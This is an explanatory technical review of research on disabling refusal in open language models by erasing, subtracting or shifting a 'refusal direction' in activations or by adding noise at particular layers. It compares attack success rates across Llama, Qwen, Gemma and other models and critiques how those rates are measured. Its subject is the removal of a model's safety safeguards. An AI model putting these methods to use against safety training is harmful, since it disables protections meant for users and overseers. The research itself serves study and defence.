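Removing the direction at every layer disables any backup that writes along it, because each new write loses that component. If layer 3 of the toy model doubled its output, the total would still be 0. A backup that used a different direction would still work.

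### Skipping the best layer

In July 2026, a participant in a short course on technical AI safety tested how much the choice of layer matters in Llama 3.1 8B. The participant first removed each layer's own direction at that layer alone, which was most effective at layer 12. The participant then compared three broader interventions on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. As with the original refusal metric, a lower score means refusal is less likely.

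| What the intervention removed | Attack success rate | Refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 12's direction, at every layer | 97% | −3.67 |
| Each layer's own direction, at that layer | 97% | −0.98 |
| Each layer's own direction, except at layer 12 | 98% | −0.96 |

Skipping the layer thought to be most important made no difference. The participant concluded that refusal is redundant across layers and that no single layer is necessary.

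The experiment supports only the narrower claim that intervening at layer 12 is unnecessary. Layer 12 still wrote its usual output, and the removal at layer 13 came immediately afterwards. If the two layers' directions are similar, that removal would have erased most of what a removal at layer 12 would have erased. In the toy model, erasing after layers 1 and 3 but not after layer 2 also leaves 0. Testing whether the model needs layer 12's contribution would require deleting only that contribution and leaving the rest of the model intact.

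Removing layer 12's direction at every layer lowered the refusal score much further than removing each layer's own direction. A plausible reason is that removing one fixed direction everywhere keeps its component at zero, whereas removing a slightly different direction at each layer leaves part of the signal in place. The success rates are too close to their maximum to show such a difference.

The experiment was small. It tested one model on 100 prompts, so a difference of one percentage point is one reply, and it used a keyword list to identify refusals. The participant read the replies flagged as refusals and found compliant answers containing words such as "illegally" or "cannot". For the two versions that included layer 12, the participant put the true success rate at 100%.

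Arditi and colleagues had also selected layer 12, at the same template token, but in Llama 3 8B. They did not test Llama 3.1, so the matching results come from two related models.

### When the direction changes from layer to layer

If one layer's direction removes refusal throughout the model because later layers keep using it, it should work less well in a model where the refusal direction changes from layer to layer. A replication on small models found this kind of difference.

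*Refusal as a Single Direction in Qwen-1.8B-Chat* computed a direction at each layer and compared them by cosine similarity. Directions from early layers differed from one another, but those from about layer 14 of 24 onward were nearly the same. The best one came from layer 15, the layer Arditi and colleagues also chose for this model. Removing it gave a compliance score of about 91%, graded by a language model, and the replies stayed coherent. The directions came from pairs of prompts that matched closely in everything except intent. Pairing the harmful prompts with unrelated harmless ones hardly changed the result, so differences in topic probably contributed little to it.

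In Llama-3.2-1B, the same method scored at most about 21%, using a direction from layer 9. Each layer's direction in this model resembled only those of its neighbours. A variant of the toy model shows why that could matter. Suppose the three layers each write 2 units, in directions at right angles to one another, and the model refuses if the amounts add up to 3 or more. Removing any one direction leaves 4 units, so the model still refuses.

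The replication's interpretation of the result was that refusal in this model occupies several directions. Removing the directions from layers 7 to 10 together raised compliance to 36%. On a larger set of prompts, compliance was 25% with layer 9's direction alone removed, 37% with the best three removed together, and 30% with the best five. Removing the directions from 15 layers gave 33% and made the replies noticeably less coherent. If refusal were simply spread over these directions, removing all of them should have stopped much more of it. Something else must keep the model refusing, or difference in means must be a poor way of finding the relevant directions in this model.

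Small size alone doesn't explain the difference. In the similarly small Falcon3-1B, removing one direction raised compliance from 2 to 94 of 100 harmful prompts, according to *refusal direction abliteration in falcon3 1b instruct*. *Refusal Structure Across Models*, from the same replication as the Qwen and Llama results, reports a peak of only about 15% for the larger Llama-3.2-3B and suggests that training choices or effects of scale may be responsible. In the Llama-3.2 models, the measured direction may also overlap with something activations share across all prompts, according to *Centered Ablation* (Dang and Ngo, 2026), though that study intervened only after the last layer.

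Similar directions at neighbouring layers are weaker evidence than they look, because each layer inherits most of its direction from the one before. The difference in means at layer $l+1$ is the difference at layer $l$ plus the difference in what layer $l$ itself wrote:

$$r_i^{(l+1)} = r_i^{(l)} + \Delta_i^{(l)}$$

where $\Delta_i^{(l)}$ is layer $l$'s average output on harmful prompts minus its average output on harmless ones. If $\Delta_i^{(l)}$ is small, the two directions will be almost identical even if layer $l$ has nothing to do with refusal. So the long run of matching directions in Qwen 1.8B shows that the signal persists, but it doesn't show that every layer in the run helps to produce it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions from the middle and late layers also matched closely, but the most effective ones came from layers 8 to 11, which suggests that the late layers mostly pass the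 signal on.

### A sufficient source layer and a necessary layer

A source layer is sufficient if removing the direction computed there stops refusal. A layer is necessary if refusal stops when that layer's own contribution is missing. In the toy model, each of the three layers is sufficient as a source layer because they all write along the same direction, but none is necessary.

If the threshold for refusal rises from 3 units to 5, the unaltered model still refuses, with a total of 6, and erasing the direction everywhere still leaves 0. But deleting any one layer's contribution leaves 4, which is now too little for refusal, so every layer is necessary. The attack works equally well at both thresholds, so its success doesn't show whether every layer is necessary.

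Arditi and colleagues describe their direction as necessary and sufficient for refusal, which is a claim about the direction and not its source layer. But "necessary" is too strong for Llama-2 7B, which can still refuse after the edit if its system prompt tells it to. They tested the edited model with 12 different system prompts, and attack success averaged 30%, compared with 77% for the edited Qwen 7B. The wording of the prompts can't fully explain the gap, because Llama-2's default safety prompt barely reduced attack success in the edited Qwen models. Llama-2 seems to respond more strongly to such instructions.

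The same caution applies to sets of neurons. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) installed refusal in four models through neurons chosen by two methods. Both sets of neurons produced refusal, although they shared only 3% to 6% of their combined neurons, so neither set was the only place where refusal could be installed.

Tan tested which parts of Gemma 2B are needed for refusal by replacing the outputs of chosen parts on a harmful prompt with their outputs on the matching harmless one. Replacing a single attention or MLP block had little effect. Replacing a whole group could have a large effect, as with the attention blocks in layers 6 to 12, or the MLPs in the same layers, when Tan replaced their outputs at the last token. Tan also found eight attention heads that together accounted for about 90% of the effect on the three prompt pairs tested. But replacing those heads' outputs did not lower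 the refusal rate on a larger and more varied set of requests.

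## Is changing activations at a single layer enough?

Most of the attacks described so far take a direction from one layer and erase it at every layer. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) gives the usual reason, which is that adding the direction at one layer is enough to cause refusal, but removing refusal requires ablating it at every layer. The paper cites Arditi and colleagues for both claims, but an appendix to their paper contains evidence against the second.

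In that appendix, they subtracted the difference vector only at its source layer. In Llama-3 8B, where the source layer was 12, this stopped refusal as completely as ablation did.

| Intervention on Llama-3 8B | Harmful requests refused | Replies judged safe | Loss on harmless text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 97% | 0.195 |
| Ablation at every layer | 1% | 15% | 0.213 |
| Subtraction at layer 12 only | 1% | 16% | 0.441 |

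The last column measures how badly the model predicts the answers it gave to harmless questions before the intervention, so lower is better. Subtraction did worse than ablation on this measure in all 13 models, probably because it pushes harmless activations outside their normal range.

Arditi and colleagues also note that the subtraction could be made permanent by changing one bias vector, a fixed list of numbers that the preceding layer's MLP adds to its output. The permanent version of ablation edits 65 matrices in the same model. Being able to make the subtraction permanent with one vector does not show that safety training stored refusal in that vector.

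### One layer against all of them

In March 2026, a research team shifted the activations of harmful prompts towards those of harmless ones, at either one or two layers, in three Llama and three Qwen models. It compared the results with ablation, which erases a direction, at every layer. The tests used 159 requests from HarmBench, with Llama Guard as the judge.

| Model | Unmodified | Ablation at every layer | Shift at one layer | Shift at two layers |
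|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.6% | 70.7% | 77.1% | 80.4% |
| Llama-2 13B | 1.3% | 46.5% | 79.3% | 83.8% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1.6% | 72.7% | 74.7% | 83.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.2% | 77.9% | 79.4% | 81.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.1% | 79.5% | 84.4% | 83.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 8.8% | 57.6% | 45.8% | 75.9% |

Changing activations at one layer matched or beat ablation on all three Llama models, though the lead on Llama-3.1 8B was only two points. On Qwen 2.5 32B, it scored 12 points below ablation, and beating ablation required changing two layers.

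The one-layer figure for Qwen 2.5 14B is doubtful. The team marked the two-layer figure as the model's best result even though it is lower, and in a separate sweep no single layer did better than 66.7%. If the sweep is more reliable, changing one layer was less effective than ablation for this model too.

The 33-point gap on Llama-2 13B probably overstates the advantage of the one-layer change. Ablation did poorly on this model partly because of the layer its direction came from. A direction from layer 24 gave 46.5%, while one from layer 22 gave only 26.4%. The team searched for its direction between layers 15 and 25. Arditi and colleagues searched more widely and chose layer 26, which is just outside that range unless the two groups number layers differently. Their edited model complied with 61.0% of HarmBench requests without a system prompt, though a different classifier judged the responses.

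The team suggests that refusal may be localised rather than distributed, because changing one or two well-chosen layers worked better than intervening on the whole network. But the two attacks differ in more than the number of layers they change. Ablation sets one component of an activation to zero, while the shift moves the activation towards where a harmless prompt would have put it.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* offers a scale for comparing such changes, developed on true-or-false judgements rather than refusal. Suppose a component has the value $h$ on a harmful prompt and $s$ on a matching harmless one, and an intervention sets it to $v$. The dose is

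$$\lambda = \frac{2v - h - s}{h - s}$$

which is +1 if nothing changes, 0 if the component lands halfway between the two values, and −1 if it takes the harmless value. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the harmful average had a component of 7.8 along the refusal direction and the harmless average had 2.8. A complete shift to the harmless value is a dose of −1. Ablation sets the component to 0, which works out at −10.6/5, or about −2.1. So even at the same layer, the two methods would apply different doses along this direction, and the shift can also change other directions.

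Isolating the effect of the number of layers would have required making the same kind of change at one layer, at two and at all of them. The closest comparison is in the last two columns of the table, where going from one layer to two raised attack success by 2 to 30 points on every model except the 14B, whose result is doubtful. Changing more layers therefore generally helped when the kind of change stayed the same, which counts against the idea that a single layer holds all of refusal.

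The shift also harmed ordinary abilities, which attack scores don't measure. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the one-layer version raised perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) on everyday instructions from 6.1 to 12.9, while ablation raised it only to 6.5. On Llama-2 13B, the one-layer version lowered the score on GSM8K's arithmetic problems from 28.0% to 21.4%. In Arditi and colleagues' tests, ablation lowered the same model's score by 0.3 points.

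### How success changes with depth

For its main results, the team searched for the best layer only at roughly 30–60% of each model's depth, so the layer it found had to be a middle one. It also swept nearly the full depth of two models. These have 40 and 48 layers, so each row below pairs layers at similar relative depths.

| Approximate relative depth | Llama-2 13B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
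| 12% | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| 26% | 34.0% | 5.0% |
| 36% | 40.3% | 14.5% |
| 43% | 82.4% | 43.4% |
| 50% | 79.9% | 61.0% |
| 64% | 73.0% | 66.7% |
| 74% | 72.3% | 39.0% |
| 88% | 77.4% | 24.5% |
| 94% | 81.8% | 23.3% |

Llama-2 and Qwen both kept refusing after a change in the first eighth of their layers. The attack's success rate in Llama-2 doubled between layers 14 and 17 and stayed high through the last layer. In Qwen it rose gradually, peaked at layer 30 and then fell.

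Much of the measured attack success at Llama-2's late layers is spurious. After a change at layer 38, the model repeated a single word hundreds of times, yet Llama Guard counted 81.8% of its replies as successful attacks. Some replies at layer 32 also repeated one sentence over and over. Phrase lists are known to count gibberish as compliance, and here a classifier meant to judge content did the same. In Qwen, a change at layer 45 raised perplexity only from 6.6 to 7.5, so the model probably kept both its fluency and most of its refusals.

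A broad range of layers in Llama-2 worked about equally well, so the exact peak means little. Layer 17 scored highest at 82.4%, and layers 20 and 23 both scored 79.9%, a difference of four replies out of 159.

### Deleting what one layer writes

Changing activations at one middle layer can stop refusal, but Kwon (2026) found in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* that switching off part of that layer had almost no effect.

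The study is mainly about prefill attacks, in which the attacker starts the model's reply with a few words of agreement and lets the model continue. Kwon also tested whether refusal depended on some compact part of the model by deleting attention outputs while the model responded to ordinary harmful requests. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers of 12 attention heads each, deleting any one of the 336 heads did not change the refusal rate. Deleting all the attention in layer 12 left it at 100%.

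A result of zero everywhere could mean that the deletion code had not worked. To check this, Kwon measured the model's scores for the next token. They changed substantially when Kwon deleted a single head, and about five times as much when Kwon deleted layer 12's attention. The deletions therefore did change the model's computation, but the model still refused.

The first layer was the only exception. Without its attention, the model produced neither refusal phrases nor sensible answers. With all attention removed, it gave the same meaningless string in reply to every prompt, harmful or harmless. Judged by refusal rate alone, both deletions would have looked like successful attacks. Kwon discovered the problem by reading the replies.

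Kwon reports whole-layer results for only two layers of the small Qwen model, and doesn't give the number of prompts. The full layer-by-layer test was on Phi-3-medium, a 14-billion-parameter model with 40 layers. Deleting the first layer's attention in that model cut refusals from 100% to 69% and made the text more repetitive. No other deletion lowered refusal by 30 points or more, and Kwon describes the refusal rates as near their ceiling. But the test used only 16 prompts, so a deletion had to eliminate at least five refusals to reach that threshold.

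The experiments also did not intervene on the MLPs. This is a serious gap, because Tan found that the MLPs wrote most of the refusal signal in Gemma 2B. Kwon acknowledges that a compact mechanism could still exist in the MLPs.

### Why the two results are compatible

Kwon concludes that refusal is distributed and redundant, while the March team suggests that it may be localised. The experiments conflict less than these conclusions do, because they remove different things. The component of an activation along the refusal direction is a running total of what earlier layers have added. Erasing the direction at the start of layer 15 sets that total to zero, cancelling the contributions of 14 attention blocks and 14 MLPs, along with anything in the original token vector. Deleting the attention output of layer 12 removes one of those 28 contributions, apart from any changes the deletion causes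 in later layers. As in the three-layer toy model, the stream can lose one contribution and still hold enough for refusal, even though erasing the running total at the right point would stop refusal.

Deleting an attention output is also less selective than erasing a direction, because it removes everything the attention block wrote instead of only the component along that direction. This is a likely reason why deleting the first layer's attention output wrecked the text, since every later layer works from what the first one wrote.

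Other results fit this account. Wollschläger and colleagues erased a direction throughout the same small Qwen model and reached an attack success rate of 53%, so the right kind of white-box change can weaken refusal in that model. Kwon writes that no internal intervention in the study removed refusal selectively, but the study's experiments with directions only added them to restore refusal and never erased one. Tan found that replacing a single block's output in Gemma 2B had little effect.

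Deletion can also understate a component's role if later components normally work against it. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* found that such opposition is common in four models that judged statements true or false. One or two neurons carried just over half of the signal for the correct verdict, and 52 of 81 later components that these neurons could influence pushed against the signal in proportion to its strength. Components involved in refusal may face similar opposition, but this experiment didn't test for it.

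### Bringing refusal back at one layer

Researchers have also tested whether changing activations at one layer can restore refusal after an attack. Prefilling the opening words of the reply cut refusals in Qwen 2.5 1.5B from 100% to 3%. Kwon then replaced the whole activation at the start of the reply with the average activation from harmful prompts, and the model refused every request again. The average from harmless prompts restored refusal just as well at nearly every layer, so the first result is weaker evidence than it looked. Any large disruption at that point seems to stop the prefilled words from influencing the model, which then goes back to refusing.

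In a more careful version, Kwon measured the average difference between the model's activations when it refused normally and when it complied after a prefill, then added this difference at layer 12 over the first half of the reply. This raised the refusal rate from about 0% to 74% on 100 requests not used in the measurement, but only from 12% to 18% on harmless requests with the same prefill. Adding a random vector of the same length restored no refusals. The same procedure at layer 16 of the larger Phi-3-mini restored refusal on 69% of requests, compared with 2% for a random vector.

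In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) damaged six models in a different way, by training them on up to a hundred harmful examples, which removed nearly all refusals. They then ran each damaged model alongside its original and overwrote the damaged model's activations at one layer with the original's, for the prompt and for every token of the reply. Overwriting an early layer did little, but past a certain depth it abruptly restored refusal, even though the later layers still had their damaged weights. Substituting activations from a different, harmless prompt had almost no effect, so disruption alone can't explain the recovery.

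The step came around the middle of Llama-3.1 8B, but about four-fifths of the way through Yi 1.5 9B. By that depth in each model, the original model's activations contain enough for the remaining layers to produce a refusal. The method transfers everything the original model has computed up to that point, so it doesn't show that the layer at the step did the computing.

### Why the middle works best

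Changing activations at an early layer can fail because there is little refusal signal to remove yet. Tan found that this signal grows until about layer 12 of 18 in Gemma 2B. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers. Removing the part of the refusal direction associated with harmful requests had almost no effect at layer 9 but a clear effect at layer 20.

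A change at a single layer can also fail because later layers rebuild the signal. An early change leaves most of the request's content in the residual stream, so later layers can compute again that the request is harmful. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from activations, addresses this problem more generally by fitting erasers layer by layer, each on activations that the earlier ones have already changed. Erasers fitted separately to the unmodified model may leave some of the concept behind, because a change at one layer alters the activations at every later layer.

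Tan's early erasure in Gemma 2B doesn't settle whether the model rebuilds an erased refusal signal, because the signal's ordinary build-up could also explain its return. The March team recorded only the replies, not the signal at later layers, so rebuilding remains a conjecture for the team's early changes.

The explanation for failures at late layers is less certain. Earlier layers could already have read the refusal signal and written their results, which may lie in other directions. Changing the original signal at a late layer would then leave those results in place. This would explain the decline in Qwen 2.5 14B, but none of these experiments traced such a process.

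Late layers also hold information about the wording of the reply. Arditi and colleagues left out the last fifth of the layers for this reason, but they offered it as an intuition and did not test it. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* adds some evidence. Removing the same part of the direction at layer 31 affected whether the model refused, and it also changed some refusals from first-person statements that the model could not help to impersonal warnings that the request was dangerous.

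Llama-2 13B's repetition of "Sure" may have a similar cause. "Sure" is a common opening for a willing answer, and the team computed its shift from activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the reply begins. Near the output, the average for harmless prompts at that token probably encodes an opening word of this kind. If the shift pushed every new token towards that average, the model would keep repeating the opening word instead of continuing its answer. This is a guess, which researchers could check by measuring how much the late shift raises the score of "Sure".

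## Is the most vulnerable layer the same in every model?

The most vulnerable layer differs between models, even when its position is measured as a share of the model's depth. The directions that Arditi and colleagues selected came from layers between 26% and 78% of the way through a model. But their 13 models differed in size, developer, training data and chat template, so the range doesn't show why the layer differs. Later studies changed fewer things, by comparing a model before and after further training, or by building models that differ only through chance events in training. Sometimes the most vulnerable layer changed when only the test was different.

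### Disturbing one layer with random noise

In *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for the most vulnerable layer without computing a refusal direction. They added a random vector to the activations at one layer while the model generated its reply, and repeated this at every layer of 12 open models. They used 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and collected 43,200 replies.

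They first rescaled the random vector $\epsilon$ so that its entries had the same mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ as the entries of the activation $x$:

$$x' = x + \mu(x) + \sigma(x)\,\frac{\epsilon - \mu(\epsilon)}{\sigma(\epsilon)}$$

Noise with the same mean and standard deviation as the activation also has the same length. Unrelated vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles, so adding the noise typically turns the activation by about 45 degrees. This is a large change, although Gu and colleagues call such disturbances "minor". Its size probably explains why noise could break refusal here when Leung's removal of a random direction did not. Removing a random direction removes only the activation's small component along it.

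Let $A_i^{(l)}$ be 1 if noise at layer $l$ produces an unsafe reply to prompt $i$, and 0 otherwise. With $N$ prompts, the two main measures are

$$\text{peak-layer rate} = \max_l \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i^{(l)}, \qquad \text{any-layer rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_l A_i^{(l)}$$

The peak-layer rate is the attack's success rate at the layer where it works best. The any-layer rate is the share of prompts it breaks at one or more layers. If noise at layer 1 breaks four prompts out of ten and noise at layer 2 breaks a different four, the peak-layer rate is 40% and the any-layer rate is 80%. If noise at both layers breaks the same four prompts, both rates are 40%.

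| Model | Unsafe replies without noise | Peak-layer rate | Any-layer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 13B Chat | 6% | 23% | 52% |
| Llama-3.2 3B Instruct | 12% | 47% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct | 18% | 42% | 92% |
| Llama-3.3 70B Instruct | 11% | 33% | 77% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 11% | 43% | 80% |

The any-layer rates count a success if the noise works at any one layer, so they can look alarming even when the chance at each layer is low. If the noise had an independent 10% chance of working at each of 32 layers, it would have a 97% chance of working at one or more of them.

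The judge's mistakes add up in the same way. Gu and colleagues used the language model QwQ-32B as the judge, and it agreed with human labels on 79 of 100 replies. It also marked 18% of Llama-3.1 8B's undisturbed replies as unsafe, while the March 2026 team measured 1.6% for the same model on HarmBench. The prompts were different, but Gu and colleagues used AdvBench, whose requests are blunt and usually easy to refuse, so some of the 18% is probably judging error.

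### One model, several peaks

In the four models that Gu and colleagues examined most closely, attack success often peaked at several layers instead of one. The highest peak was also at a different layer in each pretrained base model than in the instruct model its developer made from it. In Llama-3.1 8B, it was at layer 25 in the base model and layer 17 in the instruct model. In Qwen 2.5 7B, it was at layer 24 in the base model and layer 19 in the instruct model.

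So the later training may have moved the most fragile point towards the middle of the model. But the comparison is hard to interpret, because a base model has no trained refusal to break. The judge marked 49% of the Llama base model's replies as unsafe even before any noise was added. A peak in that model shows where noise most increases an already high rate of unsafe replies, which may have little to do with refusal.

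The choice of noise matters too. Gu and colleagues repeated the Llama-3.1 8B sweep with three random seeds, each producing different random vectors.

| Peak-layer rate in Llama-3.1 8B | Seed 42 | Seed 45 | Seed 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 66% | 60% | 55% |
| Instruct model | 42% | 56% | 65% |

The base model looks far more fragile than the instruct model with the first seed, but less fragile with the third. Gu and colleagues responded by using seed 42 for all their main experiments. This makes the results reproducible, but it doesn't make that seed typical, and it gave the instruct model its lowest peak success rate of the three. They report the success rates for each seed but not the layers where they peaked, so we don't know whether the peak layer also changed.

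With 100 prompts, a success rate of 42% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so a layer that scored 38% might be just as vulnerable. Choosing the layer with the highest of 32 such scores partly selects for chance error.

Gu and colleagues also tried choosing the added vector with gradients, which show how a small change at a layer would affect the model's output. This doubled the instruct model's peak-layer rate, from 41% to 82%, so a layer's fragility depends heavily on the direction of the disturbance. It may also depend on the kind of disturbance. Gu and colleagues' noise worked best at layer 17, but in the July 2026 course experiment on the same model, removing a layer's own refusal direction at that layer alone worked best at layer 12. There is no reason to expect both methods to work best at the same layer, because noise damages anything a layer's activations carry, while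 removing a direction targets one component.

### Prompts that fail at many layers

Gu and colleagues also recorded which prompts failed at which layers and found that a prompt that failed at one layer usually failed at almost all later layers. They concluded that vulnerability depends largely on the prompt and how the model represents it, rather than on a faulty filter at one layer.

Some of this clustering may have nothing to do with the noise. A prompt that gets an unsafe reply from the undisturbed model will probably get one after noise at many layers too. That could apply to 18 of the 100 prompts in the Llama instruct model and 49 in the base model. If the judge misreads replies to a particular request, that prompt would also appear to fail at many layers. Leaving out the prompts that failed without noise would give a cleaner test.

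The clustering also can't be complete. In Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, 92 prompts failed at some layer, but only 42 of them, fewer than half, failed at the peak layer. The remaining 50 failed only at other layers. Gu and colleagues write that the peak layer drives most successful attacks, based on a correlation of 0.8 across models between the peak-layer rate and the any-layer rate. But a correlation across models doesn't show how many prompts the peak layer accounts for within one model.

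### Did retraining move the peak?

If one layer were a fixed weak point, strengthening the model against disturbances there might fix it. Gu and colleagues tested this with Layer-wise Adversarial Patch Training. They collected 4,862 cases in which noise at a known layer had turned a safe reply into an unsafe one, and used 60% of them for training. For each training case, they added noise at the same layer again, then adjusted the weights to make the original safe reply more likely.

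The training lasted only 20 steps. To protect the model's ordinary abilities, they then averaged the trained weights with the original ones:

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \lambda\,\theta_{\text{trained}} + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{original}}$$

They chose the largest $\lambda$, up to 0.5, that kept accuracy on a test of common-sense questions within 5 points of the original.

After retraining, noise succeeded less often at layers across the whole model. The peak layer also changed in all six models, but the peaks that Gu and colleagues report for the models before retraining don't always match those from their main sweep.

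| Model | Peak in the main sweep | Peak before retraining | Peak after retraining | Peak-layer rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, base | 24 | 27 | 14 | 44% → 25% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 19 | 14 | 19 | 36% → 13% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, base | 25 | 23 | 15 | 40% → 20% |
| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct | 17 | 17 | 14 | 35% → 30% |
| Llama-3.2 3B, base | – | 17 | 16 | 33% → 20% |
| Llama-3.2 3B Instruct | – | 9 | 7 | 60% → 28% |

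The second and third columns describe the same unmodified models and should agree, but they differ by five layers for Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. Gu and colleagues use this model to show retraining moving the peak from layer 14 to layer 19. Their main sweep had already put the unmodified model's peak at layer 19, and by that measurement retraining didn't move it. The retraining comparison seems to use prompts from the new collection of failures instead of the original 100, which could explain the mismatch, but Gu and colleagues don't discuss it.

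In Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, the peak was at layer 17 in both measurements and at layer 14 after retraining. However, Gu and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.1$ for this model, so the final version kept only a tenth of the change from retraining, and its peak-layer rate barely fell. They also list rates labelled "pre" and "post", which appear to belong to the layers just before and after the peak. Before retraining, all three rates were 35%. If that reading is right, layer 17 was tied with its neighbours, and a small change to the weights could easily make another layer the peak.

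The peaks in the Qwen and Llama-3.1 base models moved by 13 and 8 layers, much more than the two measurements differed. These are the strongest evidence of a real shift, but these models did not refuse reliably to begin with. Retraining also flattened the profiles, and the highest point of a flat profile moves easily by chance.

Gu and colleagues trained a version on the same safe replies without noise, which could have served as a control, but they used it only to compare training time and memory. Without knowing where its peak fell, we can't tell whether training against noise moves the peak more than any other light retraining does. The improvement at untrained layers is less surprising than it sounds, since the training cases came from many layers.

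Gu and colleagues conclude that the most vulnerable layer is unstable and that repairing layers one at a time may become "whack-a-mole". Their figures support the first conclusion, partly because the measured peak moved even between two tests of the same unmodified model. The second is a reasonable worry, but the experiment doesn't settle it, because retraining reduced the peak-layer rate in every model.

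### Twelve models from three pretraining runs

Comparing models that differ only in random aspects of their training shows how much the chosen layer depends on chance. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, used one-billion-parameter base models from a public collection that includes three pretraining runs for each set of training data. The three runs differ in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. The researchers then gave every base model the same safety training, varying only the order of the examples.

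In their main result, nearly the same subset of 3,212 jailbreak prompts worked on two models built from the same pretraining run, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation was 0.81 for models from separate runs on the same data, only slightly higher than the 0.78 for models pretrained on different data.

In an appendix, Chang and colleagues ran the sweep of Arditi and colleagues on twelve of the models, four from each of three pretraining runs on the same data. Each model has 16 layers, and they computed a direction for each layer at seven template tokens, giving 112 candidate directions per model.

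No candidate passed the standard filters in all twelve models. The most successful candidate, from layer 11 at the second-to-last token, passed in only five. In five other models, including all four from the first pretraining run, no candidate passed, so to choose one, Chang and colleagues dropped the limit on changes to harmless behaviour.

They then removed two directions from each model, one at a time. One was the direction the sweep had chosen for that model, and the other was the direction from the fixed position at layer 11. The table shows how often the models answered plainly harmful requests, according to WildGuard, a classifier that labels refusals.

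| Pretraining run | Layers chosen for its four models | Answered before removal | Own direction removed | Layer 11 direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9, 9, 9, 10 | 22–25% | 95–97% | 43–51% |
| Second | 9, 11, 9, 11 | 28–30% | 80–98% | 92–95% |
| Third | 10, 11, 10, 10 | 27–28% | 88–98% | 90–95% |

WildGuard misses some refusals, so the true rates are probably lower, but those errors can't explain differences this large. Removing a random direction changed the rate by at most 2.5 percentage points in the three models where this was tested.

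Within this family, the selected layers are fairly close together, at 56% to 69% relative depth. The range may be artificially narrow because the filters excluded every layer after 11, the layer selected for three models. The four models from the second run differ only in the order of their safety-training examples, yet the selected layer was 9 for two of them and 11 for the other two. The selected token varied more than the layer, from the first of the seven template tokens to the last.

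The fixed position worked well in every model from the second and third runs and poorly in every model from the first. All three runs used the same data and the same kind of safety training, so chance differences in pretraining determined whether a direction from layer 11 was useful. A developer who found a good layer in one model could not safely assume that it would work in a retrained copy.

In two models, removing the direction chosen by the sweep worked less well than removing the one from the fixed position. The first model answered 79.9% of requests after Chang and colleagues removed the sweep's direction, from layer 9, and 95.1% after they removed the fixed-position direction. The second answered 87.6% and 91.0%, but both of its directions came from layer 11, so only the token differed. Random variation in the replies is unlikely to explain either gap, because in two other models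 the sweep chose the fixed position itself, and the two tests of the same direction differed by at most 0.3 points.

A likely reason is that the sweep ranks candidates by the first-token shortcut rather than by full replies, so a slightly weaker direction could rank first. The filters might also have removed a better candidate.

The five models for which nothing passed all the filters are also relevant to how strict the filters should be. After ablation with each model's own direction, at most 0.5% of replies to plainly harmful requests were incoherent or impossible to judge. So exceeding the usual limit on KL divergence did not mean that ablation broke these models, although it may have changed harmless answers in subtler ways.

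All twelve models are small. In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) studied 24 models with up to a trillion parameters and found that refusal was spread more widely across layers, especially in the largest models.

### Moving a direction between models

Chang and colleagues also compared the refusal directions. At the fixed position, directions from models with the same pretraining run were almost identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95. For models from different runs, the average was −0.02, so the directions were nearly at right angles.

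The runs could still have produced the same mechanism. Each run starts from its own random weights, so the same concept can end up along a different direction in each model. In a space of 2,000 dimensions, the cosine similarity between two unrelated directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.02, and the raw comparison between runs gives about the same value.

A fairer comparison first lines up the two spaces. Suppose refusal lies along (1, 0) in one model and (0, 1) in another. The cosine similarity is zero, but turning the first space by 90 degrees makes the directions match. To find such a turn without using the second model's refusal direction, Chang and colleagues ran the same 512 instructions through both models, half of them harmful and half harmless. This gave about 12,700 pairs of activations, each pair from the same token of the same text. They then looked for the rotation that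 best moved the first model's activations onto the second's:

$$R^{*} = \arg\min_{R^\top R = I}\; \sum_{n} \lVert R\,x_n - y_n \rVert^2$$

Here $x_n$ and $y_n$ are a pair of activations after subtracting each model's average. The condition $R^\top R = I$ means that $R$ can rotate or reflect the space but can't stretch it, so lengths and angles stay the same. With this constraint, any mapped direction that works must come from the first model's direction, whereas a more flexible map might build a working direction out of an unrelated one.

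They removed the rotated direction from the second model and compared the result with removing that model's own direction:

$$T = \frac{\text{answered (rotated direction removed)} - \text{answered (unmodified)}}{\text{answered (own direction removed)} - \text{answered (unmodified)}}$$

$T$ is 0 when the borrowed direction has no effect and 1 when it works as well as the model's own. In one model, $T$ was 0.79, meaning that the borrowed direction raised the share of requests answered from 23% to about 80%, compared with 95% for the model's own direction.

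Without rotation, borrowed directions had almost no effect, with $T$ between −0.02 and 0.03. After rotation, $T$ averaged 0.90, and 11 of the 12 models met the criterion that Chang and colleagues had set in advance; the other scored 0.43. When the rotation was fitted to mismatched prompts, $T$ averaged only 0.04, so an arbitrary rotation isn't enough.

Chang and colleagues fitted each rotation at the first model's chosen layer, and the test worked even though the second model's chosen layer was often different. This fits the earlier evidence that a refusal direction can be useful well beyond the layer it came from.

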